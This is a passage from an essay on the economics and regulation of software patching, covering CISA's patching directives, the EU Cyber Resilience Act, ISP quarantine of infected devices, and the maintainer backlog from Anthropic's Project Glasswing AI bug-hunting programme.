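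August and Tunca likewise found that a usage tax works best for free software, unless the security risk and the cost of patching are both low. For paid software, the price already keeps out people who value it little. A rebate is best for both the vendor and society when risk and patching costs are both high, and leaving users alone is best when either is low.

Automation is probably raising both the risk and the number of patches, which strengthens the case for rebates. Taxing free software would be much harder because it has no price to add a tax to.

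### Why firms leave a scheme that helps them

To set the right rebates and taxes, a regulator has to know what protection costs each firm and how much it helps the others. Naghizadeh and Liu's 2013 mechanism removes this requirement. Each firm proposes an investment level for every firm, along with a set of prices. The regulator adopts the average proposal and taxes firms that disagree with one another. Each firm also pays the others for the benefit it receives from their spending. In every equilibrium, the group reaches its best outcome and the payments add up to zero.

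The scheme's weakness is that firms may refuse to join. Suppose ten firms share a system whose security depends on their total effort. Each expects to lose 1,000 × e^(−total effort), and a unit of effort costs 100. Acting separately, they supply 2.3 units in total, and their combined cost, including expected losses, is about 1,230. Under the scheme they supply 4.6 units, and each firm's cost is 56, with 46 for effort and 10 in expected losses. If one firm stays out, the other nine still find it worthwhile to supply 4.5 units. The outsider then pays nothing and expects to lose only 11. Every firm would prefer to be the outsider, so the scheme fails if membership is voluntary.

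A government could make membership a condition of its contracts or arrange a product discount for members. The 2015 paper by Naghizadeh and Liu also examines a tax scheme that firms do want to join, but the scheme can run a deficit that someone outside has to cover. The ten baseline firms don't have this problem, because once nine have protection, the tenth gains by joining.

### The American deadline for federal agencies

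The best-documented patching mandate covers US federal civilian agencies. CISA's 2021 order *BOD 22-01* created a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use and required agencies to fix each one by a deadline, typically three weeks. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

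Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, told Congress in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster than other flaws on average, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The Record's *CISA* reports that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. These are CISA's own figures, without a control group, and listed flaws are also the ones that make the news, which may have sped up the fixes.

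An outside measurement by Bitsight (2024) also covered private organisations. The median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was listed and 621 days if it was not, and federal agencies were roughly 60% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines, according to The Record. Most of the organisations in the data were under no order, so much of the difference between listed and unlisted flaws must come from the list itself or from how serious the listed flaws are. The size of the difference also depends on the sample, since Moody's later found a gap of only 20 days between exploited flaws and others. A better test would measure how much faster agencies fix listed flaws than unlisted ones, then compare that with the same figure for private firms. If agencies fixed listed flaws 40 days faster and private firms fixed them 25 days faster, the order would account for about 15 days.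 *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of why organisations patch, found little data on what such mandates achieve.

CISA replaced the order on 10 June 2026 with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) notes that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and its exploitation. The directive sorts flaws by whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. Deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. In the worst cases, agencies must also check whether intruders have already got in. The least urgent flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade, which may not be scheduled.

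Agencies must start meeting these deadlines on 7 December 2026. Cloud companies that sell to the government must comply with matching rules by 7 March 2027 or lose their certification, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies them. Losing government customers is a much bigger penalty than the old order carried.

Whether three days is fast enough depends on when the deadline starts. In the earlier example, half of a slow patcher's yearly risk arrives in one wave on day 4. Suppose CISA lists the flaw that day, after seeing the attacks, and an agency patches three days later. The agency still faces 52% of the slow patcher's risk, only slightly less than the 56% it would face by patching on day 14. A three-day deadline that started at disclosure would have avoided the wave. Under the new directive, the deadline can also run from when an agency finds the flaw on its own systems,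 but flaws outside the catalogue generally get more time.

Two orders from this autumn show how much the timing varies. The developers of Node.js, a program that runs many web servers, published a fix for a flaw on 21 October. After confirming that attackers were using the flaw, CISA set a deadline of 10 November (Rojas, 2026, *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw*). Agencies that waited until then were exposed for 20 days after the fix came out. For flaws in PHP, a language used by many websites, CISA allowed two days (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) reports that the directive's guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch.

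The sorting rule also puts internet-facing systems first, which lowers the chance of a direct hit (p). It leaves flaws deep inside a network until later, although an intruder who arrives through a partner uses those flaws. The directive therefore does less to stop harm spreading between organisations, even though that spread is the main reason to have a mandate.

### Duties on manufacturers and internet providers

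The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the companies that make connected products, and these take effect in two stages (Sistany, 2026, *After Cheap Discovery*). Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, even for products already on the market. The other duties, including fixing flaws, start on 11 December 2027.

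A vendor that finds a serious flaw, records it and ships the product anyway has no duty to report it until somebody exploits it. Sistany attributes this to regulators being able to see an attack but not a vendor's private list of flaws. He treats the later duties as requirements to have a process. That seems too pessimistic about one of them, because the Act also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities.

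However, a company can comply with a rule about known flaws by not looking for them. Sistany credits this objection to Eric Rescorla, who in 2004 questioned the value of finding flaws. The American directive avoids this problem because agencies' scanners report to a central dashboard, so CISA can see if an agency stops looking. No such record exists for vendors. If the argument is right, Sistany suggests, companies should find fewer flaws when they have a duty to fix known ones and there is no independent record.

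The Act's most useful requirement for the neglected cameras in botnets may be that products be secure by default and, where applicable, install security updates automatically. If a camera arrives with its own password and updates itself, the owner's cost of protection falls from 20 to almost nothing. Society benefits as long as the manufacturer's cost stays below 32.5 per camera per year, the combined value of protection to the owner and strangers. Britain has banned shared default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024. These rules cover new devices, and old ones stay in use. If cameras disappeared as slowly as machines infected with Conficker, half of the existing ones would still be online in the middle of 2029.

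Internet providers can reach those old devices. German law has required providers since 2015 to tell customers about infected machines and point them to tools for cleaning them. In the Dutch-led quarantine experiment, emailed notices made no detectable difference to Mirai infections, but cutting off the connection reduced them. A duty to notify may therefore achieve little unless the provider also has to restrict the connection. If each additional clean customer requires three help-desk calls at 15 each, quarantine costs the provider 45 and saves strangers up to 60. No provider would do this for its own sake, so an order or a payment would be worthwhile. A regulator would need to inspect only the 50 or so providers that serve half of the infected machines, rather than millions of homes.

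### Fixing shared software once

Finding flaws in a shared open-source library is a best-shot game. Suppose ten firms use the library, a search costs 50 and a fix is worth 100 to each firm. Any firm would search if it knew that no other firm would, but each hopes that another will. If all the firms behave alike, each searches with a probability of 7%, and there is a 46% chance that nobody does. If AI cuts the cost of a search to 5, the chance that nobody searches falls to 4%. But an average of 2.8 firms search, so the maintainers receive nearly three reports of the same flaw on average and still have to write, test and release the fix.

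Anthropic began a large shared defence effort, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search important software for flaws before attackers had similar models. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*). Anthropic let in more organisations in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*) and merged Glasswing with another access programme into three tiers in October (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Restricting access to the model need not leave other firms unprotected, since a fix to a common program reaches all its users. But it does leave out software that none of the partners cares about.

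The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws and now depends on how fast they can check, disclose and patch them. On the same date, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 open-source projects, with 97 of the flaws patched, as quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By 30 November, 5,087 flaws had been disclosed to 680 projects and 629 had been patched, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, about 18 flaws were disclosed each day and fewer than three were patched. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take more than four years even if no new flaws were disclosed.

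Outsiders have been more critical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's ledger by early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck's count of fixes is lower than Anthropic's and may miss fixes that maintainers released without announcement. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic through public records, so the delay has probably done little harm so far. In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that something about the data looked wrong, and he criticised Anthropic for not releasing details.

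Fixes came much faster where the organisation doing the work also benefited from it. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in connection with version 150 of its Firefox browser, 180 of them serious. As Pesoli and colleagues describe, Mozilla could handle them because it had a system for removing duplicates and for checking and releasing patches. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Volunteers who maintain free libraries do the same work, but the benefit goes to strangers.

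A subsidy should therefore pay for the maintainers' work as well as the search. In the earlier example, where one report in ten was genuine, each confirmed flaw cost 550, of which 500 went on checking reports. Suppose the maintainers spend another 300 on writing, reviewing and releasing the fix, for a total of 850. Making the search free would save 50 of that, while better evidence that made half of the reports genuine would save 440. Whoever pays for the search could require each report to include a working demonstration of the flaw and a tested patch, which would reduce the duplicates and false alarms that reach maintainers.

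Anthropic plans to publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days, starting in January 2027. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers who have been ignoring reports, but where maintainers are overloaded, it will give attackers a description of the flaw before there is a fix.

### Pooling what firms see

Data about attacks is another public good. Dykstra and Yurcik point out that each organisation sees only the attacks on its own systems, while an attacker can see which techniques work against many targets. Suppose a campaign hits ten firms and each has an independent 5% chance of noticing it. If all ten share what they see, each firm's chance of learning about the campaign rises to 40%. By contributing its own data, a firm raises each of the other nine firms' chances by about 3 percentage points but not its own, since it already has that data. This is why Bono expects firms to share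 too little.

A members-only pool prevents free-riding by refusing data to firms that don't contribute. Joining then raises a firm's chance of learning about the campaign from 5% to 40%. But the pool excludes firms with nothing useful to contribute, which often have the weakest security. Dykstra and Yurcik want the federal government to collect and publish the data through a national system modelled on public health. CISA's catalogue already does a small part of this, since any organisation can read it, including those not ordered to act on it.

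### Fixes that nobody installs

A published fix protects only the firms that install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Hardly any firms have installed a patch four days after its release. If an exploit takes hours to write, finding and fixing a flaw that attackers would not have found for years can therefore make most users less safe for several months. Automatic updates reduce this risk, as does releasing several fixes together so that firms test and install them only once.

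Firms are also falling behind on the flaws that matter most. Sistany cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and left 16% untouched, up from 12%. Qualys, a security company that contributed data, found that the median time to close a flaw stayed at nine days while the workload grew by 78%. Staff fixed flaws as quickly as before but got to a smaller share of them. A stricter deadline would not have helped much, because they were already short of time, but paying for staff or automatic updates might have.

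The workload is still growing. A Microsoft release this summer fixed 622 flaws, a record at the time. Lisa Olson, who manages the company's security updates, told a panel that recording every flaw AI finds could produce five million entries this year, according to IST's *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches* (2026). Another panellist, Bob Lord, described defenders who have stopped ranking flaws and use AI to fix them all. If that works, it would cut the cost of protection, as in scenario D.

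Mandates can also produce compliance without security, because firms will improve whatever the regulator measures. Sistany proposes measuring the share of known flaws that a vendor fixes before it releases a product. A vendor that finds 100 flaws and fixes 60 scores 60%. If it narrows its search, finds 70 and fixes the same 60, it scores 86%, but the product is no safer. The unfixed flaws also tend to be the ones that are hard to fix, such as a mistaken decision about which systems should trust each other, and these can be the most valuable to an attacker.

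Sistany proposes requiring vendors to publish the scope of their search along with the score. He thinks buyers could ask for both without waiting for a new law, and the American directive already tells agencies to review their contracts. A large buyer that refused products with a low score, or with a suspiciously narrow search, would act much like the first firm in scenario B. It would bear the burden of insisting, and the vendor's other customers would also get the safer product.
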